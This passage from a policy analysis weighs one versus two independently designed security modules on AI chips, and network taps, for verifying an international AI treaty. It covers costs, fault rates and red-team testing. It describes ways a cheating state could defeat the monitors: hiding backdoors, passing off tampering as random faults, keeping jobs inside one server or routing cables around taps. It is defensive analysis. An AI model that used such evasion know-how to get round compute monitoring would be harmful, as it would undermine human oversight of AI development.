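Now suppose the modules are closely related, so that an attack that works on A has a 40% chance of working on B. The probability that exactly one of the four does is

4 × 0.4 × 0.6³ = 0.35

One shared break out of four is therefore almost as likely with independent modules as with closely related ones. Finding no shared breaks would be more informative, because the probability of that is 66% with independent modules and 13% with closely related ones. But this result counts only if somebody tried all four attacks on B. With 20 breaks of A, inspectors could distinguish the two cases much more easily, since they would expect about two shared breaks if the modules were independent and eight if they were closely related, but the parties should have replaced module A long before it had been broken that many times.

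A checklist also covers only the kinds of sharing that somebody has thought of. According to the IAEA's 2009 report, engineers working with older analogue controls assumed that common-cause failures came from slow processes such as corrosion and wear, but software made that assumption false. Treaty inspectors who asked only whether Intel and AMD designed their memory encryption separately might likewise have approved the pair and missed the weakness that both designs had.

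### Paying teams to break both modules

Inspectors could learn more by hiring teams to attack the pair. The IAEA does something similar for its own equipment. According to its 2001 glossary, outside laboratories often assess the vulnerability of devices that run unattended, and under the 2022 edition, vulnerability assessment is part of approving equipment. The agency also requires tests of how components work together, even if each has passed on its own. Under a treaty, the teams should likewise attack the comparator, the pairing and the casing as well as the two modules.

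Teams attacking the pair of modules would try to produce a false report that the verifier's equipment accepts. They should have the advantages a prover would have, including design documents and plenty of devices to take apart. If a team succeeds, the parties know that the pair is inadequate and can see why.

If every team fails, the parties learn much less. To be 95% confident that an attempt has less than a 1% chance of success, they would need 299 failures in a row, and each attempt would have to be as good as the prover's. Ten failures would show only that the chance is probably below 26%, which is too loose a bound to confirm even the 10% chance of being broken that the earlier illustration gave a single module. The prover can also put in far more work than a test team. Ten people working for six months put in five person-years, which a state with 300 specialists could match in about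 six days.

Inspectors can get more from each test by recording how long the second break takes. Suppose two teams attack the modules in opposite orders, with these results:

| | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | Module A, 200 days | Module B, 60 days |
| Team 2 | Module B, 180 days | Module A, 190 days |

Team 2 took 180 days to break B from scratch, but team 1 took only 60 after breaking A. Team 1 probably learned something from A that helped, and inspectors should find out what it was. Breaking B first does not seem to have helped team 2 much with A. Team 1 might just be better at attacking modules like B, so inspectors would want several teams to attack the modules in each order.

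AI agents could make this comparison much fairer, at least for firmware. Inspectors could have many copies of one model attack module B, giving half of them a full account of how module A was broken. Since the copies would otherwise be identical, differences in skill wouldn't distort the result. Physical attacks would still need people and laboratories.

The parties' contracts with testing teams should pay for each module broken and offer a larger prize for breaking both. If they pay only for breaking both, a team that has broken one may keep quiet while it works on the other.

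Choosing the teams is harder. A state that expects to be the prover may want to save a good attack for later use, so its specialists have a reason to hide what they find. The verifier's specialists have a reason to disclose attacks, because a forged report would deceive the verifier. They should lead the search for ways to forge reports, while the prover's specialists look for ways a module could leak the prover's secrets. Teams from other countries could work on both.

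The parties could also hide known flaws in some of the test devices to see how thoroughly the teams search. If a team finds only three of ten planted flaws, its failure to find a real one is weak evidence that none exists.

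## What does a second module cost in area, power, money and complexity?

A second module brings other expenses besides paying teams to attack both modules. For the total, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* offers only the hypothetical example mentioned earlier, in which redundancy raises the cost of the security hardware from 5% of the AI chip's cost to 10%. The paper doesn't specify what the first 5% would buy.

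On a $30,000 chip, the second 5% comes to $1,500, or $6 billion across the 4 million chips mentioned earlier. How close the real cost is to that depends mostly on what the module does. A module that only signs reports can be tiny, but one that inspects everything the AI chip sends and receives has to process data as fast as the chip transfers it.

### A module that only signs reports

Two open designs suggest how large a second module might be. OpenTitan is a complete security chip. Caliptra is a root of trust that manufacturers build into their own data-centre chips, where it measures the software the chip starts with. CHIPS Alliance, which publishes Caliptra, describes the design's scope as "deliberately minimalistic."

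CHIPS Alliance puts Caliptra's area at 0.49 square millimetres on an advanced manufacturing process, not counting its read-only memory. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* reports that Nvidia's Rubin GPU has two pieces of silicon, each around 800 square millimetres. Caliptra would add about 0.03% to their combined area, and a second module of the same size would add another 0.03%.

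OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024) gives the chip's size as 4.1 million gate equivalents, a unit based on the area of one simple logic gate. At four transistors per gate, that is about 16 million transistors. Nvidia says its Rubin GPU has 336 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A treaty module takes up a small share of an AI chip because AI chips are so large. On a small chip, even a small module can take up more area than any other block. In *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential*, Ciani et al. (2024) built OpenTitan into a research chip of 7.28 square millimetres. It was the largest block on the chip, even though they had cut its main storage from 2 megabytes to 64 kilobytes.

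A second module's power draw has to be estimated. If a module the size of Caliptra drew as much power per unit of area as a 1,200-watt AI chip, it would draw about 0.4 watts. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, 4 watts would be less than 0.2% of the site power for each GPU. Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt Rubin site, as reported by ServeTheHome, imply about 40,000 GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts each.

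### Why duplicating a processor core is cheaper

Safety engineers often duplicate only part of a chip. In OpenTitan's area breakdown, the block containing the processor core takes up 6.5% and the main memory 18%. Adding a second core would therefore add far less area than adding a second OpenTitan.

Other methods save even more over full duplication. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Microarchitectural Hardware Fault Detection for Application-Specific Requirements* (2024) assumes full duplication doubles a core's area. Running the program twice on the same core adds about 6%, and a scheme with extra checking hardware adds 24%. In *Timing Fragility Aware Selective Hardening of RISCV Soft Processors* (2026), duplicating selected parts of a processor added 23% to its area and 9% to the power it used while switching.

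These methods catch random faults well, but they save area by sharing parts. The same attack would defeat two cores that share a memory, a key and a random number generator. An independently designed module needs its own version of each, so the parties should expect to pay for a whole second module.

### A module that inspects all the traffic

Fingerprinting is one of the simplest things a module could do with data. Ciani and colleagues designed OpenTitan to run at 500 MHz. Its fingerprinting circuit needs 1.25 clock cycles per byte, so at that speed it can process at most 400 megabytes a second. When the data came from the chip's main memory, the rate was closer to 150 megabytes a second.

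The table shows how many of these circuits, running at maximum speed, would be needed to fingerprint all traffic on each of Rubin's main connections. The last column uses OpenTitan's figure of 32,300 gate equivalents per circuit and again assumes four transistors per gate.

| Connection | Nvidia's peak data rate | Circuits needed | Share of Rubin's transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the host computer | 256 gigabytes a second | 640 | 0.02% |
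| To other GPUs | 3,600 gigabytes a second | 9,000 | 0.3% |
| To the GPU's memory | 22,000 gigabytes a second | 55,000 | 2% |

A purpose-built circuit would be faster, so the transistors for fingerprinting are a smaller obstacle than the connections. A module in the path between GPUs needs a receiver and a transmitter for every link it interrupts, and a second module needs its own copy of the traffic. If the comparator holds data until both modules approve it, traffic can move only as fast as the slower module approves it.

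The module may also have to interpret the data or repeat some of the work, because fingerprints alone can't show whether a calculation belongs to a declared training run. If the treaty needs only reports, the module could fingerprint a random 1% of the traffic between GPUs, which would take 90 of OpenTitan's circuits instead of 9,000. But a module that must block forbidden work would have to check all the traffic.

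Nobody appears to have measured how much power a full-rate treaty module would use. If each one used 50 watts, adding a second module to each of 100,000 chips would take 5 megawatts, or 2% of the site's power. The 5% illustration is therefore probably far too high for the silicon in a signing module, but could easily be too low for a module that inspects everything.

### Measured examples: TeeM3 and TNIC

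Two recent prototypes show what separate security hardware requires when it does a limited job at high speed. Both run on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure.

*TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) divides a chip into tiles, each holding a processor core, an accelerator or some memory. A small unit between each tile and the chip's internal network checks every request for protected memory and blocks those from tiles without permission. Since the unit is outside the core, a flaw in the core doesn't disable the check.

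The unit takes 57% as much logic as a simple processor core, or 18% as much as a larger one. When programs used the main memory heavily, the checks slowed them by less than 1.5%. Transfers to the fast memory inside a tile slowed by up to 20%, because that memory responds in a single clock cycle and leaves no waiting time during which the check could run. A database showed no measurable slowdown.

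TeeM3 needs little hardware because it compares addresses and identity numbers without interpreting the data. A similar unit could stop a prover's software from altering a monitor's records, but it couldn't distinguish declared training from secret training.

*TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi et al., 2025) moves the trusted hardware to the network card. A circuit on the card adds a counter and a code calculated with a secret key to each outgoing message, so the receiving card can detect altered, replayed or dropped messages. This circuit uses 2.6% of the logic on the card's FPGA, and the whole network card design uses 16.6%.

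The delay is more significant. Producing a code for a short message took 23 microseconds, including 16 to move the data to and from the card. Sending messages took 3 to 20 times as long as on a similar card without the codes. The circuit has to work through each message in order, so longer messages take longer. The delay could be a serious problem for AI training if GPUs had to wait for each other's results.

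TNIC's network ports also run at 100 gigabits a second, and Rubin's links to other GPUs carry 288 times as much. Designers could use many circuits in parallel, but neither prototype shows that a module can keep up with a current AI chip.

Neither prototype was designed for a treaty's prover. Asmussen and colleagues exclude physical attacks unless the designer adds memory encryption, and Giantsidi and colleagues trust the card's manufacturer and supply chain. The treaty's parties would have to pay for protection against physical attacks and against a compromised manufacturer or supply chain.

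### Costs outside the chip

Signal runs three brands of secure enclave for a fraction of a cent per user per year, but it rents products that other companies have already developed. Treaty parties would have to pay for a new design.

There seems to be no published budget for a second module. Suppose that 100 engineers work on it for five years at $300,000 each per year, and that the first factory run and certification cost another $50 million. The total is $200 million before any chip goes into service, which is $50 per chip over 4 million chips or $2,000 per chip over 100,000. If the treaty covered fewer than about 133,000 chips, these costs alone would exceed the $1,500 per chip allowed in the flexHEG illustration.

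Keeping the team employed would cost another $30 million a year. Each design also needs its own reviews. NCC Group (2023) spent parts of two months assessing Caliptra for Microsoft and produced a 71-page report. Treaty parties would want deeper reviews and would have to repeat them as the firmware changed.

The flexHEG proposal also calls for close supervision of the factories, including background checks on staff, independent testing of every guarantee processor and a representative of each major bloc on site at all times. Keeping one person on site for all 168 hours of the week takes just over four inspectors working 40 hours each, so two blocs would need about nine inspectors per factory. Their salaries are a small expense, but a company may be very reluctant to let a rival state's inspectors into a plant that also makes its commercial chips, and making the two modules in separate plants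 requires two companies to agree.

A finished device needs both modules, so a shortage of either stops production. Bloc B could slow bloc A's AI industry by delivering its modules late. Each side could stockpile the other's modules, but it would have to store and guard them, and some would go out of date.

The casings may well cost more than the modules inside them. Nesting two casings roughly doubles the casing cost, while exchanging casings between the blocs, as described earlier, requires only one per device.

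Updates would also take longer. If each maker needs between 10 and 50 days to prepare an update, with every length equally likely, one maker takes 30 days on average, while the slower of two takes about 37. Each bloc then has to inspect the other's code, and either can delay the release by raising objections. Any change to the shared specification would require changes to both modules, though a flaw in only one might not require changes to the other.

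### How many chips would stop by mistake?

Suppose that a treaty covers 100,000 chips and a chip locks whenever one of its modules develops a fault. If 1% of modules do so each year, chips with one module have 1,000 lockouts. With two modules, the chance that a chip locks is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199

or about 1,990 lockouts a year. The 1% is only an assumption, since nobody has fault records for such modules. The calculation also leaves out faults in the comparator and cases in which two working modules disagree.

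If each lockout idles a chip for a week, the extra 990 lockouts waste 6,930 chip-days, or about 0.02% of the total. This figure understates the harm to a large training run, because one stopped chip can interrupt thousands of others. The second module causes 2.7 more lockouts a day on average. If all 100,000 chips were working on one job and each lockout delayed the whole job by ten minutes, the job would lose 27 minutes a day, or 1.9% of its time.

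At the failure rate cited earlier for large clusters, 100,000 GPUs would already have about 48 unexpected hardware failures a day. Adding a second module would increase interruptions by about 5%. Operators could cope with that, but the faults also create a problem for the verifier.

### Passing off tampering as a fault

A prover that tampers with a module may trigger a lockout. It can then claim that the module failed on its own, which becomes more believable as genuine failures become more common.

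With 1,990 genuine lockouts expected a year, chance would typically move the total by about 44. If the parties knew the fault rate exactly, an extra 200 lockouts would stand out. But if they knew it only to within 10%, the prover could add about 200 without clearly exceeding the expected range. With one module per chip and the same uncertainty, the prover could add only about 100.

Two hundred chips are too few for the large secret training runs that a treaty is mainly meant to prevent. But they would be very useful for practicing ways to open the casing, and the prover's engineers could report each failed attempt as a breakdown.

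Inspectors should therefore collect every failed device and examine some of them at random. If 200 of 2,190 failures were staged, a sample of 30 would have a 94% chance of including at least one. Inspectors may struggle to recognise a staged failure, though. A drilled casing leaves marks, but a voltage glitch may not, and a prover could cause real faults by letting the modules overheat. Comparing fault rates between sites would help. Comparing the two modules would also help, because a prover that had broken module A would want only module B to fail.

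A 30-day grace period would leave about 164 of the 100,000 chips running on one module at any time, and a seven-day period about 38. The prover could stage thousands of faults in the same month, so the treaty should limit how many chips may use the grace period at once. With a 30-day period, a limit of 210 would rarely affect an honest operator.

The treaty could instead add a third module and require any two to agree. A chip would then stop only if two modules failed, which would happen about 30 times a year even if nobody repaired the first fault. But the number of chips needing repair would rise to about 2,970, and, as described earlier, the rule makes forgery easier and doesn't suit two rival blocs.

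Spare copies of the two existing modules might be a better choice than a third design, which would need another design team. Each chip could have two copies of module A and two of module B, and produce a valid report as long as one of each was working. Only about 20 chips a year would stop, and a forger would still have to defeat both designs. If the modules only sign reports, the extra silicon would cost almost nothing.

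Identical copies can also repair each other. In *Trikarenos* (2024), a chip with three identical cores, the cores save their internal state to memory after an error, correct it by majority vote and reload it. This takes up to about 700 clock cycles. Independently designed modules couldn't do this, because their internal states wouldn't match.

A spare module doesn't help if heat, a power fault or a firmware bug disables both copies. It also gives the prover twice as many keys to attack and needs its own entry in the register of chips.

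### When added complexity outweighs the benefit

A second module adds parts that must also work correctly, including the comparator, the link between the modules and the system that pairs them. *Who Checks the Checker?* (Rogenmoser, Sauter et al., 2026) studies this problem in chips designed to survive radiation. Engineers often triplicate a processor core and add voting circuits, but a fault in an unprotected voting circuit can defeat all three cores.

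In their design, each core took up 0.211 square millimetres. The voters and related control circuits took up 0.044 square millimetres, about a fifth as much. The voters also contributed to a drop in the chip's top speed from 108 to 95 MHz.

They solve this by making the protections overlap. The cores add error-correcting codes to their outputs before the vote, so the next part of the chip can detect and correct errors introduced by the voter. The complete design tolerated more than 99.9% of the faults they simulated. It was 2.7 times as large as the unprotected chip, compared with 3.5 times for triplicating everything. But its top speed was only 62 MHz, compared with the unprotected chip's 112 MHz.

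A treaty can apply the same principle cheaply to reports, because the verifier can check both signatures on its own equipment. A faulty comparator is much more dangerous when the device has to block forbidden work than when it only reports.

A short calculation shows how reliable the new shared parts must be. Let *p* be the chance that a prover breaks a single module, *q* the chance that it breaks both, and *c* the chance that it breaks a shared part that the second module made necessary. Assume that breaking this part is enough to cheat. The pair then fails with probability

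*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*

This is lower than *p* only if

*c* < (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

| Chance of breaking one module | Chance of breaking both | The pair is better only if the chance of breaking a shared part is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% (independent) | 9.1% |
| 10% | 5% (partly dependent) | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% (fully dependent) | Never better |
| 1% | 0.01% (independent) | 0.99% |

If a single module is poor, two are better than one even when the parts they share are mediocre. If the module is already very good, the shared parts must also be very good for a second one to help. If the modules are likely to fail together, adding the second introduces new weaknesses while removing few of the existing ones.

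The second module can also weaken the first. CHIPS Alliance lists about 70 requirements that a chip must meet to include Caliptra safely, such as keeping keys off the chip's test wiring and defending the clock against interference. Every component that shares Caliptra's internal connection must also have its own identity number, because Caliptra uses these numbers to decide which requests to accept. Adding another module to the same connection creates one more number to assign correctly.

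For most of these requirements, the chipmaker only has to state that it has complied. A treaty verifier could hardly accept such a statement from a company in the prover's country, so inspectors would themselves have to check that both modules comply.

Integration also involves compromises. Ciani and colleagues gave OpenTitan access to their chip's entire memory so it could check the other components. They also left out OpenTitan's tamper sensors and replaced its random number source with a simpler circuit. They considered this acceptable for a research prototype, but in a treaty device it would undermine a carefully reviewed design.

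Adding hardware doesn't always enlarge the trusted computing base. TeeM3 adds a protective unit to every tile, yet a program's security depends on 1.8 times less hardware than in the system TeeM3 was built from, because the core that runs the operating system no longer has to be trusted. TNIC's trusted circuit has 2,114 lines of code, which Giantsidi and colleagues compare with the roughly 2.3 million lines that enclave-based systems rely on, nearly all of them in the operating system. A small monitor with no operating system would therefore add much less for inspectors to check than a second commercial enclave would.

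## Would one better module, or checks outside the chip, do more?

In the earlier illustration, designing a second module costs $200 million before any chip goes into service. The treaty's parties could instead spend that money on improving the first module. It is a large sum for this field. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, and another $2–10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

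Whether adding a second module improves security more than spending the same money on a better single module depends on how similar the two modules would be. In the earlier example, an independent second module would cut the prover's chance of success from 10% to 1%, so a single module would have to be ten times less likely to be broken to match the pair. If the second module would fail in half the cases where the first did, the prover's chance would be 5%, and the better single module would only have to halve the risk.

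### The case for one open design

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favours joint design for states that can work together. It argues that adapting a commercial module would probably not be enough, partly because of the commercial pressures described earlier. Customers also can't easily judge how secure a chip is, and the security features are often tied to the rest of a company's chip, so other manufacturers can't copy them. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid many of these problems. They have little money, but governments could easily fund them.

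An open design may also attract better testing. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a laboratory that does 90% of its attack testing on open hardware because it is easier to study and its developers are more willing to make changes.

According to the flexHEG proposal, reviewers should be able to check firmware, software and processor logic that someone else has designed. Physical defences are much harder to check, because the science is less settled and nobody can prove that a casing will resist every drill or laser. The proposal therefore calls for the closest collaboration on the casing. This strengthens the case for a single module, since a second module would not improve the casing they share.

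### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses a computer to check a mathematical proof that a design follows its specification for every possible input. Suppose a module has to raise an alarm when an AI chip's total number of operations passes a limit. If the module keeps the total in a 64-bit counter, the counter returns to zero after about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second reaches that number in about five hours, so an hour of testing would miss the problem. An attempt to prove that the alarm always works would fail and reveal it.

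The proof covers only the rules in the specification. If the specification mentions 16-bit operations but forgets 8-bit ones, the prover can train a model in the 8-bit format without breaking any of those rules. The proof also applies to the design rather than the physical chip, so it doesn't rule out a voltage glitch that makes the counter skip.

Formal verification also takes a lot of work, and Baker and colleagues consider it hard to apply to complex systems. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and people have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. A treaty module could use something far smaller, such as seL4, whose developers had proved by 2009 that its code meets its specification. Baker and colleagues expected AI to reduce the work such proofs take, which would leave the specification and the physical chip as the main difficulties.

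Inspectors would still have to confirm that the factory made the approved design. They can strip a sample chip layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, but inspectors can save time by stripping several copies to different depths at once. Firmware is another problem because it often measures itself when the chip starts, so a malicious version could report the approved fingerprint. Inspectors may need to read the first start-up code directly from the memory that stores it.

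### Could review miss a backdoor?

Reviewers can miss a subtle backdoor even in a fully open design. If bloc A hides one in a joint module and uses it to falsify a report, nothing else on the chip contradicts that report. In the two-bloc design, module B would contradict it even if nobody found the backdoor.

Money alone may also not be enough to make a module ten times harder to break. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had defeated every hardware security module they had obtained. That claim is probably too broad, since the four top-rated casings mentioned earlier had no publicly known break, but it is still a reason for concern.

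However, in a treaty between two blocs, a joint module doesn't need to be ten times better. When bloc A holds the chips, bloc B can rely only on its own module, so the joint module should be compared with that one module rather than with an independent pair. It has to be about as hard for A to break as B's own module. A would know the joint design thoroughly and might have planted something in it, but experts from both sides would have searched it for flaws.

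### Six layers of verification

The parties could also spend the money on checks outside the chip. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance on its own. This requires confirming that declared work is described accurately, confirming that it follows the rules, ruling out undeclared work in known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres.

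| Layer | What it observes | What would let it fail along with the chip's module |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, models and data that the chip uses | A second module in this layer shares the first one's flaw |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The prover disguises the secret traffic or keeps it off the tapped cables |
| Analogue sensors, with reruns of sampled work on trusted computers | Power draw, temperature or electromagnetic signals | The secret work resembles the declared work physically, and false records survive the reruns |
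| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Everyone who knows keeps quiet |
| Interviews | What staff reveal, sometimes by accident | Everyone who knows lies convincingly |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | The prover keeps the secret from foreign agencies |

Baker and colleagues call the layers of verification "largely independent". That seems fair for a flaw in a chip, since an engineer could still report a violation even if the flaw let someone steal a key.

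The last three layers are much less independent of each other, because one small, loyal team could defeat them all. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it. If 300 people know, the chance that nobody reports it is about 5%. If only 30 know, it is 74%. Even the 5% is too low if the same fear of punishment silences everyone. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, but a prover would tell as few people as possible, and Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people needed.

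These layers can also make the chip's module less likely to fail. A prover needs people to find a flaw, tamper with devices or alter a design at the factory. An interviewee with manufacturing experience said that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip because it requires several approvals.

A second module wouldn't help find hidden data centres, since an unregistered chip may have no module. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that finding hidden facilities is the first part of verification to become unworkable as dangerous training needs less computing power. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which located facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably detect facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100s,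 but may miss smaller ones. If the parties don't know where most of the chips are, looking for them is probably a better use of the next $200 million than a second module.

### Equipment that the verifier buys itself

Baker and colleagues say that strong hardware security matters most when the prover operates equipment from suppliers the verifier doesn't trust. A module built into the prover's AI chips would probably meet both conditions. For checks outside the chip, the verifier can buy equipment from suppliers it trusts. It can also run the same calculation on several suppliers' machines, so that a backdoor in one machine produces a mismatch.

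*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) moves the principle behind a second module off the AI chip and applies it to network taps. Each side supplies computers that rerun the declared work, and the two sets of results have to agree. The taps would ideally also consist of several simple devices from different supply chains, all computing the same hashes.

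The taps would still be in the prover's building. Cankaya doesn't expect seals or other tamper-evident devices to be enough in the near future, and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment continuously.

### How soon could each option be ready?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how feasible various mechanisms are and how long they would take to design and put in place:

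| Mechanism | Feasibility | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Secure cryptographic functions on the chip | Medium | 1–3 |
| Enclaves | Medium | 1–4 |
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 |
| Tamper-proof chips | Medium | 1–5 |
| FlexHEG | Medium | 2–5 |
| Sensors for power draw or network traffic | High | 1–2 |
| Limits on data rates between small groups of chips | High | 1–2 |
| A data centre both sides trust, for rerunning work | Medium | 1–6 |

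"High" means Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. Both ratings assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

Checks outside the chip look quicker in the table, apart from the last row. Taps and sensors only collect evidence, and if the verifier needs a mutually trusted data centre to interpret it, the whole system could take as long as a flexHEG.

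Ansari's later assessment, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is no more encouraging about on-chip security. It classifies both flexHEG and enclaves strong enough for governance as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without working prototypes. It rates physical inspection and rough power monitoring as ready to use. Ansari also cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, warns that the technology in existing chips probably has flaws that would let their owners bypass monitoring.

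Cankaya wants taps that the parties could install within weeks or months, using existing parts, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. These figures are targets in a working draft, not measurements. Even 1% of the cost of the 4 million chips in the earlier example would be $1.2 billion, six times the assumed cost of designing a second module, though manufacturing, casings and inspections would add to the module's cost.

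### One data centre, two arrangements

Suppose bloc A runs a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, eight to a server, and bloc B is the verifier. The parties are considering two arrangements:

- **Module and taps:** each chip has one jointly designed module, and B owns taps on the cables between servers.
- **Two modules:** each chip has one module from each bloc, and there are no taps.

In both arrangements, the modules report which code and data the chip used.

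| What bloc A does | Module and taps | Two modules |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a backdoor in a module it helps design | The taps may expose a large secret job | B's module reports the job |
| Finds an accidental flaw in the module B relies on | The taps may expose a large secret job | No alarm |
| Exploits a gap in the modules' specification | The taps may expose a large secret job | Probably no alarm |
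| Breaks the module B relies on and keeps the job inside one server | No alarm | No alarm |
| Lays a secret cable around the taps | The module reports the job, and inspectors may find the cable | No taps to avoid |
| Uses unregistered chips at another site | No alarm | No alarm |

With two modules, A only has to break B's, so its chance is 10%. With a module and taps, A has to break the joint module and also hide the job from the taps. Suppose A's part in the design doubles its chance of breaking the module to 20%, and the taps miss one large secret job in five. If breaking the module doesn't help A to fool the taps, A succeeds with probability

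0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 4%. The taps would have to miss half of all such jobs before A did as well as it does against two modules.

The result is different for a job inside a single server, because no data crosses the taps. A then has a 20% chance against the joint module, compared with 10% against B's. The eight chips in a server can't do the work of thousands, but A could train a model on many small groups of chips that rarely exchange data. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. As these methods improve, less traffic will cross the taps.

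Two modules also do better than a joint module with the same taps against a country outside both blocs, if the two modules' failures are independent enough. The country has to break both modules, and its chance of doing so is 1% if they fail independently. Its chance of beating the taps and a joint module it didn't help design is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. But if breaking one of the two modules gives it a 40% chance of breaking the other, its chance against the pair is 4%, and the joint module with taps is the better choice.

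Nobody has shown that taps would catch four large jobs out of five. A tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would handle 8,640 terabytes a day, so it could keep only a small random sample. If a secret job accounts for 1% of the traffic, a sample of 300 random pieces has a 95% chance of including at least one from it. The verifier then has to recognise that the piece isn't part of the declared work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

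### What each arrangement exposes

With two modules, B's module can continuously read everything that A's 10,000 chips process. The comparator limits what the module can send out, but B's module could still be used to try to leak data through timing or other side channels, or to lock the chips.

A jointly designed module also reads everything, but A can inspect its design and doesn't have to accept a processor made by its rival. The taps read only the traffic between servers, though that can include model weights and training data. In Cankaya's design, as in the Secure Gateway Device described earlier, B receives only hashes. The secure facility that checks A's data releases only an answer in an agreed format. A tap that only copies the signal can't stop a chip from working.

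Encryption is the biggest obstacle. Taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the facility has the keys, and either could make A's models easier for outsiders to steal. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports a possible conflict with Security Level 5, a standard meant to protect AI models from the most capable states. The keys also link the two checks. If the joint module encrypts the traffic, a prover that breaks the module could disguise the secret data before it reaches the taps, and the 4% figure would be too low.

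### Conditions that favour each option

If the parties have only a year or two, they will probably have to rely on inspectors, taps and sensors, and accept wide margins of error. These checks also suit chips already in service, because nobody has to redesign the chip. The best taps would record traffic between individual chips, but Baker and colleagues note that this would require changes to fast, proprietary connections. Taps between servers are much easier to add.

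A joint module makes more sense if there are several years to prepare and the rivals are willing to explain their designs to each other. It also works better than rival-built modules when there are three or more blocs, because each new bloc adds reviewers rather than another processor that can lock the chip. It may not have to wait for new AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think a processor and casing that fit around existing chips could take one to two years to develop, and another year to produce and install.

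Two modules built by rivals are most useful when there are exactly two blocs, neither will accept a shared design, and both object to a permanent foreign presence in their data centres. The blocs would still have to let inspectors into factories to watch the devices being assembled. Cable taps require more access during operation, because somebody has to guard the cables for as long as the treaty lasts. A state that refuses such guards but allows close supervision of its chip factories has a stronger reason to choose on-chip modules, whether one or two.
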